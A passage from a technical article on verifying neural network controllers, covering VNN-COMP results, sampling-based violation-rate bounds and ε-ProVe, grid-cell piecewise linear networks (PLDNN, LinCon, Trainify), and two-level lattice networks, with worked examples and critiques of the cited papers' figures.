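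Halving an input box can tighten the bounds on every neuron, whereas branching on a neuron directly fixes only that neuron. In the worst case, branching on $k$ ambiguous neurons produces $2^k$ cases. With $K/\gamma = 10$ and an error that is linear in the box width, a uniform grid needs $10^n$ boxes for $n$ inputs, which equals $2^k$ when $k$ is about $3.3n$. By this rough measure, five inputs are as bad as 17 ambiguous neurons, and 12 inputs are as bad as 40. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons but only five inputs, so splitting its inputs is sensible.

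Splitting inputs also works for functions that have no "on" and "off" states, such as the sines in a robot's equations of motion or the squared speed in the cruise-control limit. A verifier can also branch on these functions by dividing the range of an intermediate value, but the function remains nonlinear in each case.

PyRAT splits inputs on smaller networks and neurons on larger ReLU networks, while CORA splits both in the same search.

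### Results from VNN-COMP

VNN-COMP is an annual competition that compares neural network verifiers on hardware of equal cost. Eight teams submitted tools in 2025, and one withdrew. The other seven finished in this order: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT, CORA, NNV, nnenum and SobolBox. The organizers scheduled the 2026 competition for 24 and 25 July in Lisbon.

A tool earns 10 points for each correct answer, loses 150 for each wrong one and gets nothing for "unknown" or a timeout. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100. A tool can therefore score 100 on a benchmark even if it leaves many of the problems unsolved. The ranking also favours tools that enter many benchmarks. α,β-CROWN and PyRAT entered all 25, while CORA entered nine.

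Four of the benchmarks involve control and have few inputs:

| Benchmark | What the verifier checks | Inputs | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Rules for collision-avoidance advice | 5 | 13,000 |
| LinearizeNN | Whether a taxiing aircraft's command stays close to a linear formula | 4 | 203,000 |
| cersyve | Neural certificates for controlled systems | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 |
| LSNC-ReLU | Stability of a quadrotor under a neural controller | 6 | 275 |

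ACAS Xu now consists of 186 problems, each with a limit of 116 seconds.

The LinearizeNN benchmark bounds a continuous command directly. It uses the runway controller of Katz, Corso and colleagues, connected to the generator that replaces the camera. In each part of the state space, the command must stay within a fixed distance of a linear function of the inputs. The competition's file format can't express a bound that varies with the inputs, so the benchmark's designers added connections that copy the inputs to the output, followed by a linear layer that compares the command with the linear function.

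LSNC-ReLU replaces the quadrotor's equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them, so that verifiers that support only ReLU networks can run on it. But a proof then applies to the approximation, and it extends to the original equations only if one can also bound the approximation error.

The competition also includes an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs, but a controller of that size may not be verifiable over a wide range of states. The classifier's properties concern changes to the pixels of a particular image, and if the changes are small, many neurons stay on or stay off. A controller's region may cover every distance and speed at which the rule applies, so a much larger share of its neurons can be ambiguous. Another benchmark, Relusplitter, rewrites a network so that more of its neurons are ambiguous, without changing what the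 network computes, and this makes the same property harder to verify.

The survey by Marzari and colleagues compares tools on policies trained by reinforcement learning. Many of the tools took similar times on ACAS Xu but differed more on the other tasks. Methods that propagate bounds, including α,β-CROWN, scaled better than exact solvers.

For most problems in the competition, nobody knows the correct answer in advance. If the tools disagree, a reported violation counts only if the tool provides a valid counterexample. A false "safe" could go unnoticed if no other tool finds the violation. SoundnessBench, one of the 2025 benchmarks, tests for these false answers. Every problem in it has a violation that the designers tried to hide from standard searches, so any answer of "safe" is wrong and probably points to a bug.

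### Transformers and diffusion controllers

The 2025 competition included two small vision transformers that classify images, one with two layers and one with three. The verifier has to prove that the label stays the same if every pixel value changes by up to 1/255. To make verification feasible, the designers reduced the number of layers and attention heads and replaced the usual layer normalisation with a simpler kind. The models classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

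Neither of these transformers is a controller, and the survey by Marzari and colleagues describes verifying transformer policies as an open problem. A transformer's attention mechanism uses softmax and multiplies values that both depend on the inputs, so fixing every ReLU doesn't make the network linear. A transformer may also take a history of varying length as input, and verification then requires specifying which histories are possible.

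A diffusion controller starts with random noise and runs a network repeatedly to turn the noise into a command. Neither the competition's benchmarks nor the survey's table of methods includes one. A proof would have to treat the noise as additional inputs and cover every run of the network. Ten runs could have ten times as many ambiguous neurons as one. Gaussian noise is also unbounded, so the proof would have to assume that the noise stays within some range, leaving a small probability that it falls outside.

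### Estimating the violation rate from samples

If a proof would take too long, we can evaluate the network at random states to estimate the violation rate $p$, which is how often the command breaks the rule. We draw $N$ independent states uniformly from the region and let $X_i$ be 1 if the command at the $i$-th state breaks the rule and 0 otherwise. The estimate $\hat{p}$ is the average of the $X_i$.

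To find out how many samples are needed, one bounds the probability that the estimate is too high by $\varepsilon$ or more. For any $t > 0$, Markov's inequality gives

$$\Pr(\hat{p} - p \ge \varepsilon) \;\le\; e^{-tN\varepsilon} \prod_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}\left[e^{t(X_i - p)}\right] \;\le\; e^{-tN\varepsilon + Nt^2/8}.$$

The last step uses a standard bound for variables between 0 and 1. The right-hand side is smallest at $t = 4\varepsilon$, where it equals $e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$. The same bound applies to an estimate that is too low, so

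$$\Pr(|\hat{p} - p| \ge \varepsilon) \;\le\; 2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}.$$

This is Hoeffding's inequality. If the probability of a larger error must be at most $\delta$, it is enough to take

$$N \;\ge\; \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

An error of at most 0.02 with 99.9% confidence requires about 9,500 samples ($\ln(2000)/0.0008$). The number of samples is the same for two inputs as for 128, and the size of the network affects only how long each evaluation takes.

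(Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, print the same calculation but give 10,362. Their method needs two estimates and divides the 0.1% between them, which would require about 10,368 samples for each.)

### What the samples can't rule out

An estimate of the violation rate doesn't guarantee anything about any particular state that wasn't sampled. If the spike in the braking controller were a thousand times narrower, the chance that any of 9,500 samples would hit it would be under 4%. All the samples would probably pass, and the conclusion that the violation rate is at most 2% would be correct, but the car would still speed up towards the obstacle at one particular distance.

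If no sample breaks the rule, we can bound the violation rate more tightly than Hoeffding's inequality does. With a violation rate of $p$, the probability that all $N$ samples pass is $(1-p)^N$. For 9,500 samples, this is below 0.1% if $p$ is more than about 0.073%, so we can claim with 99.9% confidence that the violation rate is at most 0.073%. At that rate, a controller that makes ten decisions per second could still break the rule about once every 2.3 minutes if it met states in the same proportions as the samples.

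Claiming a violation rate of at most one in a million requires 6.9 million samples without a violation. Estimating the rate to within one in a million by Hoeffding's inequality would require 3.8 trillion samples. Marzari and Marchesini acknowledge that their method takes a lot of computation when violations are very rare.

Another problem is choosing which states to sample. Marzari and Marchesini study recurrent policies, which keep a memory of past observations as a list of numbers called the hidden state. In a navigation task on a 4-by-4 grid, sampling hidden states uniformly gave a violation rate of 23.87%, but the exact rate among hidden states that can occur was 1.44%. Their tool, RNN-ProVe, trains a classifier to recognise hidden states that can occur and discards the other samples. It kept 127,359 of a million samples and estimated a rate of 1.42%, in 0.03 seconds instead of 223. The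 stated error margin allows for the classifier's mistakes.

### Finding boxes by sampling

A violation rate doesn't show where the controller is safe. Marzari and colleagues propose ε-ProVe, which enumerates safe regions by combining sampling with input splitting. It evaluates the network at $N$ random states in a box. It lists the box as safe if the command follows the rule at all of them, and as unsafe if the command breaks the rule at all of them. Otherwise it halves the box and repeats the process on each half, down to a minimum size.

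The range of sampled outputs is quick to compute, but it always lies inside the true range, so a box listed as safe may contain a violation. To limit this risk, ε-ProVe uses a result by Samuel Wilks. If less than a fraction $R$ of a box is safe, the probability that all $N$ samples are safe is less than $R^N$. With $R = 0.995$ and $N = 3{,}500$, the values used in the paper's experiments, this is about $2.4 \times 10^{-8}$. The paper therefore claims, with 99.9% confidence overall, that at most 0.5% of each box listed as safe is unsafe.

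The overall confidence depends on the number of boxes, because each one adds a chance of error. The paper's theorem counts only the boxes that ε-ProVe lists, but it should count all the boxes that ε-ProVe tests. With 3,500 samples per box, the claimed 99.9% confidence holds for up to about 41,000 tested boxes.

The same theorem guarantees that ε-ProVe finds a certain share of the safe region, but this guarantee is much harder to use. If every input runs from 0 to 1 and the smallest boxes have width $w$, the guarantee requires $1 - R < w^n$ for $n$ inputs. With $R = 0.995$, the smallest boxes must be wider than 0.07 for two inputs and wider than 0.35 for five. To use boxes of width 0.1 with five inputs, $R$ would have to exceed 0.99999. Keeping the same error probability per box would then require about 1.75 million samples in each. Guaranteeing that few safe states are missed therefore brings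 back the exponential growth with the number of inputs.

In the experiments, ε-ProVe missed few safe inputs. For one network with two inputs, its safe boxes covered 78.5% of the input region, while the exact safe share was 79.1%. ε-ProVe took 0.4 seconds, and the exact method took 234 minutes. For a robot's navigation network with 22 inputs, ε-ProVe found 545 boxes covering 64.72% of the region in about a minute. A separate estimate of the safe share, based on a million samples, was 67.59%.

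For two other networks, ε-ProVe listed the whole region as safe, and VeriNet, a formal verifier, confirmed both results. This suggests a practical combination in which sampling finds the boxes and a sound verifier then tries to prove each one safe. A proof would remove the remaining 0.5% of doubt about a box.

RF-ProVe takes its candidate boxes from randomised decision trees rather than repeated halving. It trains the trees on sampled states, then checks each box by sampling again inside it. PREMAP instead uses linear relaxations and branch and bound.

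The survey by Marzari and colleagues compares how well these methods find unsafe states. Coverage is the share of the unsafe region that a method finds. Two of the tasks are VCAS, which avoids aircraft collisions by changing altitude, and Dubin's rejoin, in which an aircraft must join another in formation.

| Task | Method | Coverage | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Exact enumeration | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
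| VCAS | PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 90.48% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| Dubin's rejoin | PREMAP | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| Dubin's rejoin | ε-ProVe | 85.02% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| Dubin's rejoin | RF-ProVe | 90.08% | 0.3% | 66 s |

On VCAS, RF-ProVe was about 21,000 times faster than exact enumeration. It also had the highest coverage and the shortest time on Dubin's rejoin, for which the survey gives no exact result. On a simulated lunar lander, however, ε-ProVe reached similar coverage in 12.2 seconds, compared with 59 seconds for RF-ProVe.

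A list of unsafe boxes isn't enough to keep a device safe, even with an error of 0%. PREMAP found 90.8% of the unsafe region on VCAS, so a device that overrode its controller only in the listed boxes would miss the other 9% or so. Listing safe boxes and overriding the controller everywhere else is better, because a safe state missing from the list reduces performance somewhat but doesn't cause a violation.

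All the policies in the survey's comparison have discrete actions, for which ε-ProVe typically samples the difference between two actions' scores. For a continuous command, it would sample the limit minus the command instead. The statistical guarantees would be the same, since they depend only on whether each sampled state passes or fails, but the running times and coverage could differ substantially.

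## Networks that are linear on each cell of a fixed grid

The methods described so far leave the trained network unchanged and divide the input space until the bounds on every part are tight enough. One can also choose the division before training and design the network so that its command is a linear function of the state on each part. Tian, Zhi and colleagues (2023) call this design a piece-wise linear decision neural network (PLDNN) in *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks*. Its linear pieces are the cells of a grid the designer chooses, whereas the linear pieces of an ordinary ReLU network depend on its weights and can be extremely numerous. Proving a bound on the command of a PLDNN then takes one evaluation of the network per cell and some simple arithmetic.

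### How a PLDNN computes a command

Suppose input $i$ runs from $L_i$ to $U_i$, and the designer chooses a cell width $d_i$ for it. The first layer of the network rounds each input $x_i$ to the limits of the interval that contains it:

$$l_i = L_i + \left\lfloor \frac{x_i - L_i}{d_i} \right\rfloor d_i, \qquad u_i = l_i + d_i.$$

In the paper's running example, two inputs each range from −2 to 2 and the cells are 2 wide, so there are four cells. Every state in which both inputs are negative, such as (−1.3, −0.4), becomes the list (−2, 0, −2, 0).

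The hidden layers receive only these $2n$ numbers. They can be of any size and use any activation function. Their output is a list of coefficients, which the last step combines with the original, unrounded state:

$$a = b + c_1 x_1 + \dots + c_n x_n.$$

The hidden layers receive the same input for every state in a cell, so all those states get the same coefficients. The command still varies within the cell, because the last step uses the exact state. For $m$ commands, the network outputs $m(n+1)$ coefficients.

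### Training and extraction

Tian and colleagues train PLDNNs with DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions. It trains two networks together. One of them, the critic, estimates the total future reward $Q$ of taking an action in a given state. The other is the controller, and each training step changes its weights in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. For a PLDNN, the estimate changes with the coefficients as follows:

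$$\frac{\partial Q}{\partial b} = \frac{\partial Q}{\partial a}, \qquad \frac{\partial Q}{\partial c_i} = \frac{\partial Q}{\partial a}\, x_i.$$

Ordinary backpropagation then carries these derivatives through the hidden layers. It can't carry them through the rounding layer, whose output is constant within each cell, but it doesn't need to, because all the trainable weights come after that layer. DDPG needs no changes, since a PLDNN has the same inputs and outputs as an ordinary controller. On the four tasks with published training times, PLDNNs took 6 to 30% longer to train than ordinary networks.

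After training, one feeds the network a single state from each cell and records the coefficients. The resulting table has one linear rule per cell and gives the same commands as the network, so it could replace the network on the device. Extracting the rules took less than 0.05 seconds in the paper's experiments.

### The predecessor with constant actions

The same research group had already trained controllers on grid cells in *Learning on Abstract Domains* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) and developed the idea into a tool, *Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2022). A Trainify network also receives the limits of a cell instead of the exact state, but it outputs the command directly, so the command is constant on each cell. Bounding the command over a region only requires listing the commands of the cells that overlap the region.

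Trainify refines its grid during training. It starts with large cells, trains the network, and checks the required properties with a model checker, a program that explores all possible sequences of cells. If a property fails, Trainify splits the cells where it failed and resumes training. Halving a cell along every axis would create $2^n$ new ones, so Trainify splits it only along the inputs that appear in the property. In one task, an underpowered car must drive up a hill, and the property "the car reaches the top" involves only the position. Trainify therefore never splits cells along the speed axis for this property, which could be a drawback if the best command depends strongly on the speed.

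With a constant command, predicting the next state no longer involves the network. In the paper's example, the position $p$ is between 0 and 0.2, the speed $v$ is between 0 and 0.02, and the command is 0.001. The next speed is $v + 0.001 - 0.0025\cos(3p)$, which lies between −0.0015 and 0.0189. The paper prints −0.0035 to 0.0165, which leaves out some speeds the car can reach. Trainify computes such ranges with SciPy, a general numerical library. SciPy's optimisers aren't usually guaranteed to find the true maximum, so this step could in principle make a proof unsound.

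Using constant actions reduced reward little in these experiments. The Trainify controllers earned more reward than ordinary networks in four of ten comparisons, the same in four and less in two. Jin and colleagues attribute the differences to floating-point errors, but this is hard to believe for the two comparisons where Trainify earned less, with rewards of −29 instead of −26 and −27 instead of −24.

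### The exact range on a cell

A PLDNN controller is itself a linear function on each cell, whereas CROWN and similar methods use linear functions only to bound a network's output on a box. Setting each input to its upper or lower limit, according to the sign of its coefficient, therefore gives the exact range of the PLDNN's command. Apart from rounding errors, this method is sound and complete. Unlike repeated halving, it works even if the command's maximum exactly equals its allowed limit.

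Tian and colleagues print the four rules that they extracted in their running example. Applying the formula to them gives these ranges:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $b$ | $c_1$ | $c_2$ | Lowest command | Highest command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 to 0 | −2 to 0 | −0.1661 | −1.7438 | −1.8228 | −0.17 | 6.97 |
| −2 to 0 | 0 to 2 | −0.2040 | −1.8006 | −1.8680 | −3.94 | 3.40 |
| 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 | −0.2755 | −1.8885 | −1.9342 | −4.05 | 3.59 |
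| 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | −0.2955 | −1.9022 | −1.9436 | −7.99 | −0.30 |

In the first row both $c_1$ and $c_2$ are negative, so the command is highest where both inputs are lowest. At (−2, −2) it is $-0.1661 + 3.4875 + 3.6456 = 6.967$. It is lowest at (0, 0), where only $b$ remains. (Strictly speaking, each cell excludes its upper edges, so the command gets arbitrarily close to −0.17 without reaching it.)

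Over all four cells, the command ranges from −7.99 to 6.97, so its magnitude stays below 8, by a margin of only 0.013. It violates a limit of 7 at some states, such as (1.9, 1.9), where the command is −7.60. These states form a triangle in the corner near (2, 2), with sides of 0.52 and 0.51 along the edges of the cell. The triangle has an area of 0.13, out of 16 for the whole region, so the violation rate is 0.82%. ProVe would have had to approximate the triangle with small boxes.

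If a region overlaps several cells, one cuts it along their borders and applies the formula to each part. In this example, both inputs start between 0.7 and 0.9. This box lies inside the last cell, and the command on it is between −3.76 and −2.99.

### Limits on combinations and limits that vary

A limit on a weighted sum of commands, such as acceleration plus twice the steering angle, is no harder to check. If both commands are linear on a cell, so is the weighted sum, and the same formula gives its exact range. The formula also works when the limit is a linear function of the state, because the limit minus the command is then linear on the cell.

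The cruise-control limit, $2B(p + Tv + \tfrac12 T^2 a) > (v + Ta)^2$, squares the acceleration. Suppose the controller's only inputs are $p$ and $v$. On each cell, $a$ is a linear function of them, so the left side is linear and the right side is the square of a linear function. The left side minus the right side is therefore concave, meaning that its graph never bends upwards. Since the cell is a box, this difference has its minimum at a corner, so the limit holds throughout the cell if and only if it holds at all four corners. With $n$ inputs there are $2^n$ corners.

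### Rounding at the edges

All of this assumes that the device and the verifier assign each state to the same cell, which isn't automatic. Tian, Zhi and colleagues (2022), in *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training*, describe another tool from the same group, BBReach, which gives each cell of a uniform grid a constant action. Its formula for the upper limit of a cell rounds separately from the formula for the lower limit:

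$$u_i = L_i + \left\lfloor \frac{x_i - L_i + d_i}{d_i} \right\rfloor d_i.$$

In exact arithmetic this gives the same result as adding $d_i$ to the lower limit, but rounding errors can make the results differ. Suppose $L_i = 0$, $d_i = 0.1$ and $x_i = 0.3$. In standard double-precision arithmetic, 0.3 divided by 0.1 is slightly below 3, so the lower limit is 0.2. But 0.4 divided by 0.1 is exactly 4, so the upper limit is 0.4. The network would then receive a cell from 0.2 to 0.4, which isn't in the grid and which the verifier never examined.

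The PLDNN formula avoids this error by adding $d_i$ to the lower limit. It assigns 0.3 to the cell from 0.2 to 0.3, and the bound for that cell includes both ends. The device still needs a separate rule for states outside the grid. If $x_1$ were 2.1 in the four-cell example, the network would receive an interval from 2 to 4 and output unchecked coefficients.

### Jumps at the borders

An ordinary ReLU network is continuous, but the output of a PLDNN can jump where two cells meet. At $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 2$, the left cell's rule gives −3.94 and the right cell's gives −4.18. This difference of 0.24 is the largest jump in the four-cell example, and it is small compared with the full command range of about 15.

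The largest jump is easy to find because the difference between two linear rules is itself linear along their shared border. A designer can therefore prove a limit on the jumps in the same way as a limit on the commands. Training does not enforce such a limit, although the hidden layers that the cells share may tend to give neighbouring cells similar coefficients.

Jumps are a bigger problem when the action is constant on each cell. The commands in the four-cell example change by about 1.9 per unit of either input, so a controller that imitated them with constant actions would jump by about 1.9 times the cell width at every border. To keep the jumps below 0.24, the cells would have to be about 0.125 wide, which requires 32 intervals per input, or 1,024 cells in total.

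Jumps could make a controller more sensitive to noise, so Tian and colleagues test this by adding Gaussian noise to the state before the controller receives it. They record the total reward at 100 noise levels, averaged over ten trained controllers per task. As the noise increases, the reward of PLDNNs falls about as fast as that of ordinary networks.

This is weaker evidence about jumps than it seems, because in two of the four tasks in the paper's main results for this test, the grid has only one cell and so no borders to cross. The rewards also don't penalise abrupt commands. In CartPole, for example, the reward depends only on the angle of the pole. A controller that switched rapidly between two commands near a border could wear out a motor without losing reward.

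Trainify did better on the same kind of test. When the noise was small, its controllers lost reward more slowly than ordinary networks. Jin and colleagues explain that a slightly wrong reading usually falls in the same cell as the true state, so the command doesn't change. With a linear rule, the command changes even within a cell. In the four-cell example, an error of 0.01 in one input changes it by about 0.02.

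### Experiments with LinCon

LinCon is a tool for training and verifying PLDNNs. Tian and colleagues tested it on eight control tasks with 2 to 12 inputs, using 26 combinations of task and network. The proofs concern whole trajectories, for example that the system reaches a target region from every state in a starting box. They compared LinCon with Polar and Verisig 2.0, two tools that compute reachable sets for systems with ordinary network controllers.

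LinCon completed all 26 proofs, Polar completed 20 and Verisig 2.0 completed nine. Verisig 2.0 doesn't support ReLU networks, which rules out 12 of the 26. The largest speed-up was on a task with three inputs and a tanh network of four layers with 200 neurons each. LinCon took 3.29 seconds, which was 47.7 times faster than Polar (157 seconds) and 438 times faster than Verisig 2.0 (1,443 seconds). With 20 processor cores, Verisig 2.0 took 191 seconds, so LinCon was 58 times faster.

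The paper gives 47.7 times as the largest speed-up over Polar, but its results include one of 54.8 times, on a task with two inputs. The median speed-up over the 20 proofs that Polar completed is about 8 times, and on the smallest ReLU networks LinCon was only 1.4 to 4.7 times faster.

LinCon's running time barely depends on the size of the network, because the hidden layers no longer matter once LinCon has extracted the rules. Almost all the remaining time goes into computing how the physical system moves. On the task with the 438-fold speed-up, LinCon took between 3.24 and 3.29 seconds on each of the four networks, the largest of which had four layers of 200 neurons.

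These figures compare different controllers as well as different tools. LinCon verified PLDNNs, while Polar and Verisig 2.0 verified ordinary networks trained separately for the same tasks. All three tools use the same program, Flow*, to compute the motion of the physical system, so most of the speed-up probably comes from the simpler controllers. Engineers who have to verify an existing network can't benefit from this, because they aren't free to choose a simpler design.

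### The quadrotor

The most striking result is for a quadrotor with 12 inputs and three commands. LinCon computed the quadrotor's reachable set for 15 time steps in 1,054 seconds. Polar and Verisig 2.0 had completed two steps when they reached the two-hour time limit.

But the grid for the quadrotor has just one cell. The hidden layers receive the same 24 numbers in every state, so they always output the same coefficients. The three hidden layers of 64 neurons therefore reduce to 39 constants, and the controller consists of three linear formulas:

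$$a_j = b_j + c_{j1}x_1 + \dots + c_{j12}x_{12}, \qquad j = 1, 2, 3.$$

Control engineers have long designed such rules without neural networks. The proof is still a real result, because a quadrotor's equations of motion are nonlinear and following them in 12 dimensions is difficult. But it gives little evidence of how well the grid design works with 12 inputs, because the design's main feature, a separate rule for each cell, was not used.

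A single linear rule was enough because the task is simple. The quadrotor starts at an altitude between 0.35 and 0.4 and has to climb above 0.6, and its reward depends only on the altitude. The starting box is also small, since six of the state variables each start within an interval 0.05 wide and the other six start at exactly zero.

CartPole is a better test of the design because its controller has 16 cells, two along each of its four inputs. LinCon completed this task in 151 seconds, while Polar and Verisig 2.0 did not complete it. But the starting box is tiny. Three of the inputs have a single starting value, and the angle of the pole varies between 0.02 and 0.021 radians, a range of about 0.06 degrees.

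### How many cells a controller needs

Tian and colleagues also measured how much linear rules reduce the number of cells a controller needs. For each task, they increased the number of cells from one until the trained controller reached a set reward, once with linear rules and once with constant actions.

| Task | Inputs | Cells with linear rules | Cells with constant actions |
|---|---|---|---|
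| B1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| B2 | 2 | 4 | 100 |
| CartPole | 4 | 16 | 254 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 1 | 412 |

(B1 and B2 are small artificial systems that are common benchmarks in this field.)

A rough calculation explains why linear rules need fewer cells. If the best controller is a smooth function of the state, a constant action on a cell of width $d$ has an error proportional to $d$, while a linear rule has an error proportional to $d^2$. For the same accuracy, the number of linear cells is roughly proportional to the square root of the number of constant cells. CartPole fits this well, as the square root of 254 is about 16. On the other tasks the reduction was even larger.

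Fewer cells can also make trajectory proofs faster, because the verifier has to split a set of states that covers several cells into parts, each with its own rule. On B1, BBReach took 45.7 seconds with constant actions and LinCon took 2.31 seconds. On Tora, a task with four inputs in which a rotating arm steadies a cart on a spring, the times were 133 and 1.57 seconds. On a simpler task with three inputs, LinCon was no faster (1.3 and 1.44 seconds). BBReach uses a different program for the physics, so the cells may not explain the whole difference.

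Even with linear rules, a grid with $k$ intervals per axis has $k^n$ cells, so two intervals per axis would give the quadrotor 4,096 cells. This number grows as fast as the number of boxes in input splitting, but it is known before a PLDNN is trained, and each cell needs checking only once. A verifier that splits boxes may run for hours before anyone knows how many boxes it needs.

A designer can limit the number of cells by dividing only the inputs for which a single linear rule is too crude. If a controller has 12 inputs and only three of them need ten intervals each, the grid has 1,000 cells. Trainify's method of splitting only the cells where a property failed could also work with linear rules, though LinCon uses a uniform grid. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their interval cells suit systems with few dimensions.

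### Whether the design costs reward

During training, the rewards of PLDNNs rose about as quickly as those of ordinary networks on all eight tasks. The experiment's design partly explains this similarity, since the researchers added cells until the PLDNN reached the required reward and verified only controllers that had reached it. The results therefore show that a grid with few cells can be good enough for these tasks, but they don't show that a PLDNN with a given grid will match an ordinary network on a new task.

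A fixed grid is likely to be least efficient where the best command changes abruptly across a slanted line, such as the boundary between braking and not braking. One linear rule can't represent a sharp change inside its cell, so the designer would have to use small cells all along the boundary. An ordinary ReLU network can place a bend there with a single neuron.

### Related work since 2023

The tools in LinCon's comparison are no longer the newest. The 2026 edition of an annual competition for verifying closed loops with neural networks had four entrants (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) and 12 benchmarks (Sasaki et al., 2026). Neither Polar nor Verisig 2.0 took part, so a 438-fold speed-up is little evidence of how LinCon would compare with current tools.

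A control problem can usefully be divided into simpler parts without a grid. *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (2024) trains several controllers, each for a different set of initial states. A system therefore keeps the same controller for its whole run, and its command doesn't jump at a cell border. On five control problems, this method and two other improvements to training extended the period of proven safety by up to a factor of ten over earlier methods.

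*Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) instead keeps an ordinary network and runs a verifier during training. According to the paper, Trainify's checks should be faster because they treat the network as a black box, but the paper's own method needed fewer training steps than Trainify on most tasks.

*Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions* (2026) takes a trained network with smooth activation functions, replaces each function with a piecewise linear one, and bounds the total error this causes. The range of the simplified network, widened by the error bound, is certain to contain the range of the original. Unlike a PLDNN, this method works for existing networks, but the result is not exact, and finding the range once again requires a mixed-integer program.

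Tian and colleagues suggest replacing the linear rules with polynomials, so that each cell could be larger. The signs of the coefficients would then no longer determine where the command is highest. For example, on a cell where $x$ runs from 0 to 1, the rule $a = x - x^2$ has its maximum of 0.25 in the middle, at $x = 0.5$. With several inputs and higher powers, finding the command's exact range can become a hard problem, so using larger cells might mean losing the simple check that makes a PLDNN easy to verify.

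## Lattice networks, whose linear pieces can be read from the weights

The command of a grid-cell network can jump where two cells meet. A two-level lattice (TLL) network also has linear pieces that are easy to find, but its output is continuous and the borders between pieces can run in any direction. The network stores $N$ linear functions $\ell_i(x) = w_i^\top x + b_i$ and sorts them into $M$ groups $s_1, \dots, s_M$, which may overlap. Its command is the largest of the groups' minima:

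$$f(x) = \max_{1 \le j \le M} \; \min_{i \in s_j} \; \ell_i(x).$$

For example, a car's controller might have the distance $d$ to an obstacle as its only input, and three linear functions, $\ell_1 = -8$, $\ell_2 = d - 14$ and $\ell_3 = 2$, in the groups $\{\ell_1\}$ and $\{\ell_2, \ell_3\}$. The command is then $\max(-8, \min(d - 14, 2))$.

| $d$ | $\ell_1$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_3$ | $\min(\ell_2, \ell_3)$ | Command |
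|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | −8 | −11 | 2 | −11 | −8 |
| 10 m | −8 | −4 | 2 | −4 | −4 |
| 18 m | −8 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The car brakes at −8 m/s² when it is within 6 m of the obstacle. As the distance grows from 6 m to 16 m, the commanded acceleration rises by 1 m/s² per metre to +2 m/s², and it stays at +2 m/s² beyond that.

A TLL network is a ReLU network with a particular structure. ReLUs can compute the maximum and minimum of two numbers, since $\max(a, b) = a + \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a)$ and $\min(a, b) = a - \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b)$, and repeating these steps handles longer lists. The first layer contains the $w_i$ and $b_i$, so its weights give the linear functions directly. In a general deep network, the linear function on a piece depends on the weights of every layer and on which neurons are active. A controller with several commands uses one TLL network for each.

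### Why every continuous piecewise linear function has this form

This design doesn't limit which functions a controller can compute, as long as it may use enough linear functions and groups. *Fast BATLLNN* (Ferlez, Khedr and Shoukry, 2021) cites a 1999 result by Tarela and Martínez for this.

Let $f$ be continuous and piecewise linear, with linear functions $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_N$. The points where two of these functions are equal divide the input space into regions. Inside each region, the functions keep the same order, and $f$ equals the same one throughout. For each region, we group all the functions that are at or above $f$ there. The minimum of this group equals $f$ in that region.

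This minimum is also never above $f$ elsewhere. Take a state $x$ inside the region and any other state $y$, and draw a straight line from $f$'s value at $x$ to its value at $y$. From $x$ to $y$, the graph of $f$ either follows this line all the way or meets it somewhere while falling relative to it. The linear function for the piece where this happens is at or above $f$ at $x$, so it belongs to the group. It is also at or below $f$ at $y$, so the group's minimum there is at most $f(y)$. The largest of all the groups' minima therefore equals $f$ everywhere.

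For the car's controller, this recipe gives the groups $\{\ell_1, \ell_3\}$ and $\{\ell_2, \ell_3\}$. Dropping $\ell_3$ from the first group changes nothing, since $-8$ is below 2.

### Checking an upper limit

The minimum of a group is at least $t$ exactly when all its functions are at least $t$. To find the group's highest value over a region, one therefore solves

$$\max_{x,\,t} \; t \quad \text{subject to} \quad \ell_i(x) \ge t \;\text{ for every } i \in s_j, \quad x \text{ in the region}.$$

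This is a linear program, and the largest of the $M$ groups' results is the network's exact maximum. The region can be any convex shape with flat sides, such as all states in which the car is at most two seconds from the obstacle ($d \le 2v$).

For distances from 0 to 10 m, the car's two groups give −8 and −4, so the command is at most −4 and satisfies a limit of −3. For distances up to 11 m, the maximum is exactly −3, which is still enough to prove the limit holds, though with no margin. For distances up to 20 m, the maximum is 2, so the controller exceeds the limit, and the linear program gives a distance at which it does.

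Fast BATLLNN, the verifier that Ferlez and colleagues built for TLL networks, solves a yes/no version of this problem by checking whether all the functions in some group can exceed the limit at once. Linear programs can't express strict inequalities, so the tool may have to solve up to $N$ more of them per group to distinguish exceeding the limit from equaling it.

The tool accepts only a fixed range for each command, but the same method can handle other limits. If the limit is a linear function $h(x)$ of the state, subtracting $h$ from every $\ell_i$ makes it constant. For a limit on acceleration plus twice the steering angle, one can pair each group from one command's network with each group from the other's and maximise $t_1 + 2t_2$, where $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the two groups' minima. With $M$ groups per command, this takes $M^2$ linear programs.

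### Checking a lower limit

The command is below a limit $a$ at a state exactly when every group contains a function that is below $a$ there. One way to check whether such a state exists is to pick one function from each group, test whether all of them can be below $a$ at the same state, and repeat this for every possible choice. Even 20 groups of two functions allow $2^{20}$, or about a million, choices.

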